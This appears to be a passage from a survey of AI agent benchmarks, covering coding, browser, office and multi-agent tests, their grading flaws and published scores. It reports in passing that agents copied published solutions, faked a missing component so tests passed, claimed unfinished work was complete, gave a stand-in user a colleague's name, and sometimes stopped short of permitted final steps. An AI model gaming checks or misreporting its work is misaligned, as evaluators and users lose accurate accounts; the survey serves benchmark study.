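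One repaired task asks for a list of the applications on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, the agents followed the instruction and reported "Sample.app" or an error message, but the hidden test accepted only "Sample", so no agent passed. The repaired instruction requires removing the ".app" ending, and all five systems the team then tried solved the task.

If an instruction left out something the tests required, the team had an engineer add it rather than change the tests. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, then had to write a passing solution from the revised instruction. If the fault was in the tests, the team usually retired the task. This method makes grading fairer, but it also makes tasks easier than ordinary requests, which often leave some details for the programmer to work out.

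Copying from the web had inflated scores. During the repairs, one frontier model copied the published solution on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved only 237 of those tasks, a loss of 114 tasks, or nearly 16 points. The revised benchmark therefore lets the sandbox contact only the model while the agent is working.

It also grades each patch in a new container. Some agents that could not download a software component made a fake one outside their patch. Their patches passed in the altered sandbox but failed in a clean one.

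| Model | Harness | All 642 tasks (%) | 51 hard tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 99.4 | 98.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 99.1 | 92.2 |
| Kimi K3 | mini-SWE-agent | 97.5 | 88.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 96.9 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | mini-SWE-agent | 94.9 | 58.8 |
| Inkling | mini-SWE-agent | 89.9 | 56.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 87.2 | 52.9 |

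The full set can no longer rank the best models, since Claude Opus 5 failed only four tasks. Dan and colleagues chose the 51 hard tasks because at least two of five model families had failed them. These tasks separate the weaker models well but not the top four. The team edited the instructions of 39 of them after choosing them, so some may no longer be very hard.

Blocking the network prevents an agent from looking up a repair, but the model may have memorized it in training, because the projects and their repairs were public before the companies released these models. Nobody knows how much of the 99.4% depends on memorization.

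### Terminal-Bench

Benchmark builders can avoid published repairs by writing new tasks. Terminal-Bench does this for command-line work. Each task has a written instruction, a container with the necessary files and software, a reference solution, and tests that the agent does not see. The agent can use any commands. When it stops, the tests check what it left in the container, and the task counts as solved only if every test passes. A nearly correct result therefore fails, as in the chip-design task described earlier. In Li and colleagues' experiments with Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra in the PI harness achieved the best score, 60%.

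Terminal-Bench stays difficult by selecting tasks that current models usually fail. Models also fail tasks whose tests are faulty, so selecting for failure without checking the tests would fill a benchmark with faults like those OpenAI found among the tasks that o3 failed. A working reference solution shows that a task is possible, but the tests may still reject every other correct solution.

### ExpertCrowd-SWE

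*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) has stronger protection against this. Engineers from the freelance network Toptal wrote its 100 tasks, working on projects they knew well. The typical request is 148 words long, while the typical reference solution changes 471 lines of code. The tasks cover 87 projects and 11 programming languages.

Before a task can enter the benchmark, its real grader scores three versions of the project. The reference solution must earn exactly 1.0. The untouched code must earn 0, and so must a version that only adds a comment. Some tasks also have extra test patches, or decoys, that the grader must classify correctly:

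- For 35 tasks, a correct solution different from the author's must pass.
- For 30 tasks, a patch that cheats, for example by editing the tests, must fail.
- For 42 tasks, a lazy or empty patch must score low.

These groups overlap, and just under half of the tasks have any such patch. For 65 of the 100 tasks, nobody ran a second correct solution through the grader before release. Running one is the check most likely to catch narrow tests, the most common fault in SWE-bench Verified. A senior engineer did review every task, which should have caught some of the narrow tests.

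*SWEPatchTest* (2026) applies the same idea on a larger scale, with 27,749 correct and 54,830 incorrect patches for 619 tasks. It uses them to measure whether a set of tests accepts the correct patches and rejects the incorrect ones. However, it labels a patch correct if the patch passed the original benchmark's tests, and 342 of the tasks come from SWE-bench Pro. Where those tests are faulty, some of the labels will be wrong.

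ExpertCrowd-SWE is also designed to keep agents from seeing its answers. The sandbox is offline and hides the project's later history, and the agent cannot read the folder that contains the solution and grader. The engineers never published their solutions, and 76 of the 100 tasks are private.

Unlike SWE-bench, the benchmark gives partial credit. A grader has a list of criteria, each with a weight *w*ᵢ and a score *c*ᵢ from 0 to 1, and the weights add up to 1. The basic score is

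*r* = Σ *w*ᵢ*c*ᵢ.

Authors can mark some criteria as blockers. An agent that fails one has its score capped, for example at 0.60, even if it meets criteria worth 0.85. A few tasks also have gates, such as a rule against changing the project's own tests, and an agent that breaks one scores zero.

In October 2026, seven models attempted each task five times. The November paper gives these results, with 95% confidence intervals:

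| Model | Average score (%) | Attempts with full credit (%) | Tasks with full credit at least once | Tasks with full credit all five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3 ± 4.7 | 26.6 | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 ± 5.5 | 23.4 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5 ± 3.7 | 8.6 | 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0 ± 4.3 | 3.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5 ± 3.3 | 1.0 | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5 ± 3.7 | 3.0 | 9 | 0 |
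| Grok 4.6 | 32.2 ± 3.5 | 1.0 | 4 | 0 |

The average score includes partial credit, so it is higher than the success rate. Claude Opus 5.5 earned about two-thirds of the available credit but completed the job in only about a quarter of its attempts.

The overall scores of the two leading models are not clearly different. In a paired comparison, Claude led GPT-6 Astra by 3.6 points, but the interval, from −1.4 to 9.7, includes zero. GPT-6 Astra was more consistent and needed a median of 33 steps per attempt, compared with 160 for Claude. On 14 tasks their scores were at least 40 points apart, with Claude ahead on eight and GPT-6 Astra on six.

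Scores are much more spread out on ExpertCrowd-SWE than on DeepSWE, another set of newly written tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and the two leading models are within 0.9 points of one another on DeepSWE but 34.8 points apart on ExpertCrowd-SWE. Vrdoljak and colleagues take this as a sign that their benchmark detects differences that others miss. That may be right, but some of the spread may come from the harness, because every model gets the same plain shell on DeepSWE, while on ExpertCrowd-SWE each gets the kind of tools its maker designed it for.

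A few tasks deserve another look, including the hardest, which involves exporting code from a compiler. All seven models averaged between 2.3% and 2.7% on it. The task may be very hard, but a grader with an unreasonable requirement would produce the same pattern. The team plans an independent audit of its graders but has not yet published one.

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a different way to avoid contamination. The company licensed private code from real businesses, so neither the projects nor the solutions are on the public internet. One task is to repair a billing service that has stopped adding tax to its invoices. Claude Fable 5.1 came first at 38.8%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 33.8%, although GPT-6 Astra beat it by 17 points on ExpertCrowd-SWE. Real-SWE has only ten tasks, each attempted eight times, so the 5-point gap is weak evidence of which model is better.

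### Time and memory limits

A correct solution can also fail because the sandbox runs out of time or memory. In the original SWE-bench Pro, the grader for Go projects tested the entire project. Dan and colleagues limited it to the relevant parts on 253 tasks, which ended the out-of-memory failures and timeouts on those tasks. On some Python tasks, the testing tool automatically started up to 128 parallel processes for a small file and crashed without running a test, so the team set a limit of four. They do not report how much each change affected scores.

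Their 50-minute time limit can account for at most 13 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's failures, or 2 points of its score. The model reached the limit on 78 tasks, but the grader scores whatever patch exists at the deadline, and 65 of those patches passed.

A time limit on single commands also seems to matter little for strong models. In a separate test, mini-SWE-agent stopped any command after 30 seconds, while the harnesses Pi and OpenCode had no such limit. GLM-5.3 scored between 95.6% and 96.6% in all three, and Kimi K3 between 96.0% and 97.7%. The harnesses also had different tools, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the time limit, but a large effect would probably have shown.

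ExpertCrowd-SWE instead discards any attempt that reaches its limit of 1,000 steps or its limit on output tokens, then runs the task again. This removed 27 attempts by Claude Opus 5.5, 55 by Gemini 3.8 Flash and 2 by Grok 4.6. Counting Claude's 27 discarded attempts as zeros would have lowered its average from 67.3% to about 63.9%, practically level with GPT-6 Astra. Zero is the harshest treatment, since unfinished work might have earned partial credit, but the rule for handling limits may still matter as much as the difference between the two best models.

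A time limit also has to suit the tasks. The typical Claude Opus 5.5 attempt on ExpertCrowd-SWE lasted 80 minutes, including grading, and the typical Qwen 3.8 Max attempt lasted 100. SWE-bench Pro's 50-minute limit would have interrupted most of these attempts.

### Audit trails and their cost

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes a rule for anyone who publishes such scores: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail should accompany the score and report:

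- how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed
- which unstated details the tests require
- what the builders did to prevent leaks
- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

Ganhotra wants companies to follow the same rule for their internal benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 announcement, for example, reported a score of 73.1% on a private test called Expert-SWE but did not describe its tasks or how anyone had checked them. OpenAI's two audits also fall short, because the company published its conclusions without saying which tasks it had judged broken. Other evaluators therefore couldn't remove those tasks and recalculate their scores.

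A thorough audit takes a lot of expert work. For the revised SWE-bench Pro, 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing 200 flagged tasks and checking repairs, or about two hours per task. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified required at least 828 separate reviews, six for each of 138 tasks. Creating that benchmark had already taken OpenAI about 5,100 reviews, which still left many faulty tests. One audit is also not enough, because some faults stay hidden until an agent is good enough to produce valid work that the tests wrongly reject.

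Documenting a benchmark fully also conflicts with keeping its tests secret. Listing the details that hidden tests require would give away part of the answer, and fully describing a private task would make it public. As a compromise, ExpertCrowd-SWE publishes 24 tasks with their graders and results and keeps the other 76 private. Outsiders can judge the method from the published tasks, but they have to trust that the private ones are just as good.

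Publishing trajectories is an easier first step. OpenHands releases the full trajectories behind its index, which let researchers outside the project find the Commit0 leak with a few minutes of reading.

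## 2025 and 2026: browser tests on copied sites and on live ones

Browser tests can use copies of websites or the real ones. On a copy, every attempt can start from the same state, the evaluator can inspect the site's database afterwards, and the agent's mistakes harm nobody. But a copy stays the same for years, is usually simpler than the original site, and has no defenses against automated visitors. A live site has all the complexity that people deal with, but it may change overnight, block the agent, or let it place a real order that someone has to pay for.

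The choice between copied and live sites also affects grading. On a copy, a program can check the final state against a stored answer, as WebArena's grader does. The builders of a live test cannot look inside a shop's database, and the right answer may change from month to month, so they usually have a person or a model judge success from screenshots, network traffic and other records of the attempt.

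In late 2026, leading agents scored 98% on office tasks in a browser, while the best published score on a test of everyday errands on live sites was 33%. The tests differ in much more than whether they use live sites.

### WebArena's scores and its graders

In 2023, the best agent tested on WebArena scored 14%, while the student testers scored 78%. Steel.dev, which supplies cloud browsers for agents, collects published scores in its *Browser Agent Leaderboards*. In mid-November 2026, the top WebArena score listed there was 74.3%, from WebTactix, an agent running the open-weight model DeepSeek V3.2. That is about 4 points below the students' score, and the gap has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so WebArena no longer clearly separates the best agent from people.

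OpAgent placed second with 71.6%. According to Steel.dev, it combines Gemini 3 Pro, which plans, reviews and summarizes, with a separately trained Qwen model. The ranking therefore compares whole systems, and the gap between first and second place is poor evidence of which model or harness is better.

Some systems also used different graders from the original WebArena, which used a single model judge, and only for some answers. In *Surfer 2* (2025), five GPT-4.1 judges graded the agent's final answers by majority vote. Its developers also gave the agent a short starting prompt for each category of task.

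WebArena's original checks were a bigger problem, because they rejected a lot of good work. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, reprint the results of an earlier project in which people graded WebArena attempts by four models:

| Model | Passed by WebArena's checks (%) | Passed by people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 30.8 | 55.1 |
| GPT-4o | 25.6 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 29.5 | 33.3 |
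| Llama 3.3 | 18.4 | 22.4 |

The checks lowered the scores of the two best models the most, which made progress look slower than it was. The checks also ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, while people ranked GPT-4o higher. The percentages are consistent with about 78 attempts per model, too few to tell which of those two was better. People also judged about a fifth of the attempts that passed the checks to be failures. Claude's loss of 24 points is therefore a net figure, and the checks and people may have disagreed on more than 24% of its attempts.

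### What WebArena Verified corrected

In December 2025, ServiceNow, the company behind BrowserGym, presented a repaired version. *WebArena Verified* keeps the original sites in their containers, but its researchers reviewed all 812 tasks, rewrote ambiguous instructions and replaced the graders. ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* documentation explains the main changes:

- The agent returns a structured answer that states whether it looked something up, changed something or only opened a page. The grader converts dates, currencies and similar data to a standard form before comparing them, so "Jan" and "January" count as the same month. No model judges the answer.
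- An agent that cannot complete a task chooses a specific reason, such as "not found" or "permission denied", where WebArena accepted "N/A" for everything.
- To check what the agent did, the grader reads a recording of the traffic between the browser and the site. The recording contains each request's address and type, and the site's response.

The grader no longer passes an answer just because the right text appears somewhere in it, so an agent should not be able to pass by listing five customers when only one is correct. In another example from ServiceNow, an agent that is supposed to look up data opens the right page and stops. The original grader passed this because it checked only the page's address. The new one fails it because the agent reported opening a page, when the task was to retrieve data.

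The recordings also let an evaluator regrade old attempts without restarting the websites. If another check turns out to be faulty, the evaluator can correct past scores with almost no extra work.

The new version reduced wrong rejections by about 11% on the one agent the researchers tested. If that is a relative reduction, most of the wrong rejections remained. It also includes 95% confidence intervals and averages scores by template, so a template with many similar tasks no longer counts for more than one with few.

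A "Hard" subset takes fewer resources to run, but the paper's abstract gives its size as 137 tasks and the documentation gives 258. Anyone comparing two scores on this subset should first check that they come from the same tasks.

Even a copied site can lose parts over time. *Web$hell* (2026) used only 789 of the 812 tasks, because its researchers could no longer download the Wikipedia copy that the other 23 needed.

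Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 66.4% on WebArena Verified, according to Neurohive's *ClawBench* article. On REAL, a newer benchmark that copies 11 popular websites, Stanford AIMS Lab lists the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about 75%. Both models are well behind the best available in December 2026.

### Office work from screenshots

Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) describes a test that falls between a copied site and an ordinary live one. The agent edits files in Microsoft's own live web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The evaluator owns the files and the online folder that holds them, so a program can open each saved file and check it item by item, without a model as judge.

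There are 52 main tasks. The agent sees only screenshots, with no accessibility tree or text from the document, and works by clicking and typing at positions on the screen. Much of the Office interface is a drawn image, so the page's code would not reveal the contents of a spreadsheet anyway. Most tasks allow 120 turns, and all have a two-hour limit.

GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97%. These scores include partial credit for tasks the agents did not complete perfectly. Nearly all the lost points came from two tasks in which the agent had to follow a drawn line. On the remaining 50 tasks, Opus scored 100% and the other three models scored at least 99.5%.

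Artificial Analysis tried to make the test harder, for instance by revising tasks until a model failed them, but found no fair tasks that distinguished the best models by how well they used the browser. Five of the models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving.

In a review of seven models, misreading the screen accounted for 48% to 100% of each model's lost points. Trying again helped only partly. For four models, including Terra and Haiku, 29% to 54% of the losses were on items that the model got wrong every time.

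Agents seldom reported these errors. The prompt told them to finish once they believed the work was complete. In 349 of 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported that the work was done and mentioned no limitations.

### Clicking compared with code

Artificial Analysis also ran the office tasks without a browser. The agents received the same instructions and files, but could only run code, view an image and finish. The best models scored 2 to 3 points higher this way, and each attempt cost much less:

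| Model | Cost per attempt in the browser ($) | Cost per attempt with code ($) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.17 | 0.087 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.90 | 0.94 |

The saving was larger on 25 longer banking tasks, where the agent typically had ten source files and using code cost about 80% less for Terra and 90% less for GPT-6 Luna. Some instructions still told the agent to use Office features such as Ctrl+X, which put code at a slight disadvantage.

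Many websites have an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send the site commands directly instead of clicking through pages. To post a comment, for example, an agent might send one request instead of finding the right page, filling in a form and pressing a button. *Beyond Browsing* (2024) tested an agent that could use both a browser and the APIs of WebArena's sites. It completed 38.9% of the tasks and did better on every site than agents that had only one of the two methods. It used both in 77.7% of tasks.

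For comparison, OpenHands' browsing agent completed 14.8% of WebArena's tasks with GPT-4o in 2024. The 24-point gap on 812 tasks is far too large to be due to chance. In the office test, the best models had only about 2 points left to gain. The two experiments used different tasks, so they do not measure a trend, but their results are consistent with better models losing less accuracy when they have to click, though clicking still puts them at a disadvantage.

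APIs have drawbacks too. *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (2025) points out that they usually offer far fewer actions than a site's pages do. They can also let an agent bypass safeguards. A person who changes an important setting may have to enter a password or a code from their phone, while an agent with a powerful API key may not. A higher score with an API could therefore come partly from skipping these security checks.

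WebArena Verified's traffic check can also fail correct work by agents that use APIs instead of a browser. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes one such agent, Baya, which can create the forum post a task asks for without sending the browser request that the grader looks for. For tasks like this, Baya's researchers kept the corrected instructions but used WebArena's original outcome checks. The repaired grader is better for agents that use a browser, but it is unsuitable for comparing them with agents that don't.

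### Online-Mind2Web and the 90% claims

By early 2025, some developers were reporting success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, which has 643 tasks on 15 live websites. Xue and colleagues suspected the test was too easy, so they built a deliberately crude agent that searched Google, opened one of the results and looked for the answer there. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks.

The grading was also unreliable. WebVoyager's judge is a model that reads the agent's final message along with the screenshots, and agents often described results they had not achieved. GPT-4o, used as the judge, agreed with people on about 74% of attempts.

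As a replacement, Xue and colleagues built Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 live websites. They began by checking 650 tasks from an older collection, Mind2Web. Almost half were no longer possible or had outdated solutions, which shows how quickly a test on live sites can go out of date. They also removed ambiguous tasks and sites with strong bot protection. The crude search agent solved only 22% of a sample from the new test.

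They then tested six agents. Each started on the relevant website, with instructions not to use Google. At least two people graded every attempt:

| Agent | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Operator | 61.3 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3 |
| SeeAct | 30.7 |
| Browser Use | 30.0 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0 |
| Agent-E | 28.0 |

Xue and colleagues emphasize that three of the later agents did worse than SeeAct, which dates from early 2024. The differences are at most 2.7 points, with a standard error of nearly 4, so it is fairer to say that those three did not clearly improve on SeeAct. Operator and the newer Claude agent certainly did. The results are strong evidence against the 90% claims as a measure of general browsing ability, but they don't show that web agents had stopped improving.

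More than half of Operator's mistakes involved filters and sorting, such as setting the wrong price range or not setting one. On the tasks it solved, it took 2.6 times as many steps as a person.

Because human grading is expensive, the researchers also built an automatic judge, WebJudge. It works in three steps:

1. A model lists the requirements in the task, such as a restaurant's location and minimum rating.
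2. The model rates each screenshot for relevance and keeps the important ones, so that a long attempt still fits in its context window.
3. The model compares the requirements with those screenshots and the agent's actions, and decides whether the agent succeeded. It does not read the agent's final message.

WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of attempts when it used OpenAI's o4-mini. But the success rate it gave for the same Operator attempts rose from 58.3% with o4-mini to 71.8% with GPT-4o.

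Scores have since risen sharply. In October 2025, the best result in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* was 42.3%, for GPT-5 in SeeAct. By November 2026, Steel.dev listed Browser Use Cloud at 97.0%, GPT-5.4 at 93.0% and an agent with Claude Opus 4.6 at 90.5%. Developers may have used different judges or replaced tasks that no longer worked, so the order of these three is uncertain. But most of the rise from Operator's 61% to 97% is probably real progress, because changing the judge model changed Operator's score by only 13.5 points.

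### ClawBench's errands

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 153 tasks on 144 live platforms. Most live tests require an agent to find something, but these tasks require it to commit to something, such as placing an order, booking an appointment or applying for a job. One task, quoted on Steel.dev's *ClawBench* page, is to order a Pad Thai on Uber Eats for home delivery with the note "no peanuts".

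The researchers obviously could not let agents place hundreds of real orders. They block the final step instead:

1. A person completes the task on the live site and identifies the request that would make it final, such as the one the browser sends when someone presses "Place order".
2. While an agent attempts the task, an extension and a monitoring program watch everything the browser sends.
3. If a request matches the one the person identified, the program saves its contents and stops it before it reaches the site.
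4. All other traffic goes through, so the agent has to deal with the site's real forms, logins and defenses.

In the 153 human runs, the blocking stopped every final request and no ordinary navigation. That is good evidence that it works on the route the person took, but an agent might find another. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the protection covers only the request they marked. They left out tasks that could do harm in several places, payments they could not safely block, and sites that require a phone code or official identification.

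The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, receives the human run and five records of the agent's attempt: a video, screenshots, network traffic, the agent's messages and its browser actions. The agent may take a different route from the human, but it fails if an important field is wrong, if it stops before the final step or, in most cases, if the site blocks it.

All eight models used the same harness, OpenClaw, with a limit of 30 minutes per task:

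| Model | Success (%) | Average cost per task ($) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3 | 7.51 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1 | 1.02 |
| GLM-5 | 24.2 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0 | 1.55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3 | 1.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8 | 3.34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5 | 1.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3 | 0.11 |

There were 68 tasks that no model solved, although a person had completed each of them. Sonnet's lead over Qwen is about 1.4 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. Qwen cost about a seventh as much as Sonnet.

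The researchers had a person grade the same attempts for two of the models. For Sonnet, the judge passed 51 attempts and the person passed 53, and their verdicts matched in 93.5% of cases. For GPT-5.4, the judge passed 10 and the person 13, and their verdicts matched in 85.0%. They disagreed on 23 GPT-5.4 attempts, the sum of their passes, so no attempt was passed by both. A judge that failed every attempt would have matched the person more often, in 91.5% of cases. GPT-5.4's score is low under either grader, but the judge's verdicts can't be used to tell which tasks it completed.

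### Stopping before the last click

Agents often did most of a task and then stopped. For six of the eight models, many failures ended on the final confirmation page, with the order or application ready but not sent. Sina's *33%！Claude、GPT、Gemini 在真实网站上集体翻车* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, describes several attempts from the paper. In one, GPT-5.4 was supposed to order a Big Mac and 20 Chicken McNuggets on the food-delivery site DoorDash. It put the Big Mac in the cart, declared that both items were correct and never placed the order.

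Agents sometimes completed a task by persisting. Qwen 3.5 worked through about 40 screens of an insurance form, switched to an American postal code when the site rejected a Canadian one, and eventually submitted the form. GPT-5.4 quit the same task without taking any action.

GPT-5.4 stopped on its own in 85 of its 153 attempts and averaged only 13 tool calls per task. GLM-5, by contrast, ran out of time on 69 tasks. Sonnet typically made 64 tool calls when it succeeded and 120 when it failed, so longer attempts were not a sign of progress. Zhang and colleagues found that agents often kept retrying when they reached a bot check or a page that did not accept their input.

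A second version of the test has 130 tasks on 63 platforms. To grade each task, a program first checks whether the agent sent the right kind of final request, and then a model checks the request's contents. The only entry on TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench* ranking, from May 2026, reached the right request in 63 tasks but filled it in correctly in only 24. The ranking sorts agents by the first number and uses the second only to break ties, so an agent that reaches the right request slightly more often could rank above one that fills in far more requests correctly.

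### Why 98% and 33% can both be right

The gap is partly due to the age of the models. The office scores come from models of late 2026, and the ClawBench scores from models available that spring. In mid-November, Steel.dev still listed Sonnet 4.6 first on ClawBench, and most of its entries came from the original paper. Newer models are better at using computers. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of long desktop tasks, up from 65.7% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A current model would probably beat 33% on ClawBench, perhaps by a lot, but these rankings have no score to show how much.

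Model dates can't be the whole explanation, because the same model can do well on one browser test and badly on another. Sonnet 4.6 scored 66.4% on WebArena Verified and 33.3% on ClawBench. GPT-5.4 scored 93.0% on Online-Mind2Web and 6.5% on ClawBench. Online-Mind2Web and ClawBench both use live websites, so something other than live sites must account for most of the difference between GPT-5.4's scores.

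One possible explanation is that Online-Mind2Web left out sites with strong protection against bots, while ClawBench kept many of them and usually counts a blocked agent as a failure. Counting blocks as failures is right for measuring whether an agent can complete a user's task, but not for measuring how well a model can browse, since these sites would block a perfect agent too. Reporting blocked attempts separately would serve both purposes.

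The tasks also differ. Searching a site with filters has no consequences, but placing an order or applying for a job does, and some models refused such tasks or stopped before the final click. Developers may have trained their models to be careful at that point. An agent that stops to confirm an order behaves well when a user is there to answer, but it fails a test that requires it to go ahead. GPT-5.4's attempts were very short, which suggests that some kind of reluctance, or a poor fit with OpenClaw, lowered its score more than an inability to use websites did. Its Online-Mind2Web score came from OpenAI's own computer-use tools, so the two scores differ in harness as well as tasks.

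Grading widens the gap between ClawBench and the office test. An agent that gets 19 of 20 equally weighted items right earns 95% on an office task, but it would earn nothing on ClawBench if the item it missed were the delivery address. ClawBench's use of a model as judge affected the totals much less, since human grading raised the two scores it covered by only one or two points.

No published experiment separates these causes. An evaluator could separate them by testing a current model on a live site and on a copy of it, using the same harness, tasks and pass-or-fail grading, and giving the agent explicit permission to complete each purchase.

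## From late 2024 to 2026: tests of agents working with colleagues and with each other

In nearly all the tests described so far, one agent did the whole job. Real work often involves other people or other agents, and researchers use the word "coordination" for at least three different things:

- Delegating a subtask. One agent hands part of its work to another and gets back a result.
- Dealing with colleagues. The agent needs information or a decision from somebody else, so it has to find the right person, ask a clear question and act on the answer.
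- Changing shared work. Several agents edit the same program or records at once, and their changes have to function together.

An agent can be good at one of these and bad at another. OpenHands' scores barely changed in 2024 when its general agent delegated whole web tasks, but that experiment did not require two agents to edit the same file.

### A simulated software company

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) gives an agent 175 tasks in an invented software company. The company's four internal websites run open-source software: GitLab for code, ownCloud for files, Plane for project plans and RocketChat for messages. As with WebArena, evaluators host the sites themselves and can reset them. The agent works in its own Docker container with a browser, a code editor and a command line.

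Claude 3.5 Sonnet plays the agent's colleagues, each of whom has a profile with a name, a role and a list of responsibilities. Sarah Johnson, for instance, is the chief technology officer. The agent can message them on RocketChat, and some tasks require this because the instructions leave out information that only a colleague knows.

Each task has several checkpoints worth different numbers of points. In one task, the agent has to copy a database project called JanusGraph, build it and start it as a server, and the grader checks each stage. Most checks are short Python programs that inspect the websites, the agent's files or its trajectory. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judges work that is harder to check by rule, such as whether the agent asked the right finance director about an ambiguous form. The score for a task is

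0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × *F*,

where *F* is 1 if the agent passed every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. An agent that earns 8 of 10 points therefore scores 40%, and one that earns all 10 scores 100%.

Xu and colleagues ran OpenHands with a range of models from 2024 and early 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, completing 30.3% of the tasks with an average score of 39.3%, at about $4 per task. The formula implies that it earned about 48% of the points overall, and about a quarter of the points on a typical task that it didn't complete. Current models would probably do much better. The researchers could not afford to measure a human score for comparison.

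Some of the failures were ones a new employee would be unlikely to make:

- An agent asked a colleague, Alex, whom it should introduce itself to next. Alex named Chen Xinyi and explained why. The agent never wrote to Chen Xinyi and considered the task finished.
- ownCloud opens with a welcome message that covers the page. OpenHands, which read pages as text, often failed to close it and got no further.
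- An agent could not find the person it was supposed to question on RocketChat, so it gave another user that person's name.

Agents scored low on tasks that used RocketChat, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign that models lack communication skills. Other difficulties may also have lowered the scores, since many of the tasks that involve colleagues also involve spreadsheets, scanned documents or awkward websites. Running each task twice, once with the colleague's answer already in the instructions, would better show how much communication affects the score. The agents did better at software engineering than at administration and finance, which most people would find easier. Xu and colleagues suspect that developers have trained models mainly on code, partly because the best-known benchmarks test it and public examples are plentiful.

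The researchers also tried OWL RolePlay, a harness in which a main agent delegates to specialists. With GPT-4o, it completed 7 tasks (4.0%), compared with 15 (8.6%) for OpenHands. The gap is about 1.8 standard errors, and the two harnesses also differ in other ways, such as whether they read pages as images or text. In the trajectories, OWL's browsing agent often ran out of steps before finishing. The main agent then delegated the work again with a new plan, but the browsing agent often couldn't get back to where it had stopped, because many modern websites change what they display without changing the page's address.

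*TheMCPCompany* (2025) reuses the same simulated company to test agents that have a large set of purpose-built tools.

### Events that arrive while the agent works

In most sandboxes, almost nothing happens unless the agent acts. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests agents under conditions like those on a person's phone, where a friend may cancel a meeting while the owner is still arranging it. The benchmark is built on Agents Research Environments (ARE), Meta's platform for simulations that keep running while the agent thinks.

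Gaia2 has 1,120 scenarios on a simulated phone with twelve apps, including email, chat, a calendar, shopping and taxis. In one example of how ARE works, the user wants the agent to ask their mother for the family's streaming password and forward it to their father as soon as it arrives. The agent asks in the chat app and watches for an answer there, but the mother replies by email. The agent receives a notification and has to recognize that the email contains the password.

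ARE logs everything that happens as an event, much as OpenHands does, but the environment can also add events of its own. The scenario's author schedules each one for a fixed time or for some time after another event. The clock keeps running while the model generates text, so the situation may have changed by the time a slow model acts. An agent with nothing to do can call a tool that waits, and the simulation skips ahead to the next event. According to *ARE* (2025), the platform's first paper, time in the earlier test VendingBench moves only when the agent acts.

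For grading, ARE separates actions that only read something from actions that change something. An agent may read as much as it likes. The grader compares its changes with a list that a person wrote in advance, and applies four rules:

- The agent must have used the right tools the right number of times. Details such as ID numbers must match exactly, while a model judges free text such as the wording of a message.
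- If one change depends on another, the agent must have made them in that order.
- A change with a deadline must fall within a set window of time.
- No change on the list may be missing.

In one scenario, the agent must message several colleagues and order a taxi if nobody replies within three minutes. An agent that orders the right taxi much too late fails, although a grader that checked only the final bookings would pass it.

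This grader matched human labels on 98% of 450 trajectories, and 99% of the attempts it passed were correct. When a model judged the whole trajectory without these rules, only 53% of the attempts it passed were correct.

The best model in the paper, GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, solved 42.1% of scenarios on average across seven categories, but none of those in the Time category. More reasoning helped it with long series of changes (the Execution category) and hurt it when there was a deadline:

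| GPT-5's reasoning effort | Execution (%) | Time (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9 | 5.2 |
| Low | 52.7 | 2.3 |
| High | 69.2 | 0.0 |

When Froger and colleagues stopped counting the time that models spent generating text, GPT-5 with high effort rose from 0% to 34.4% in the Time category, and Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. Slowness was clearly a large part of the problem, so the same model could score higher if its provider had faster servers. The harness also made some scenarios harder because it allows only one tool call at a time, while those scenarios require several actions almost at once.

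### When every app is another agent

In Gaia2's Agent2Agent category, the main agent can't use some or all of the apps directly. Each of those apps has its own agent, which takes requests from the main agent by message, carries them out and reports back. The grader checks only whether the agents together made the right changes, not the messages they sent, so it can grade a scenario the same way with or without the app agents.

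The paper has no direct comparison between the two arrangements, but a rough one is possible. The Agent2Agent scenarios are versions of 160 ordinary ones chosen from five categories. The table sets each model's average in those five categories beside its Agent2Agent score:

| Model | Using the apps itself (%) | Through app agents (%) |
|---|---|---|
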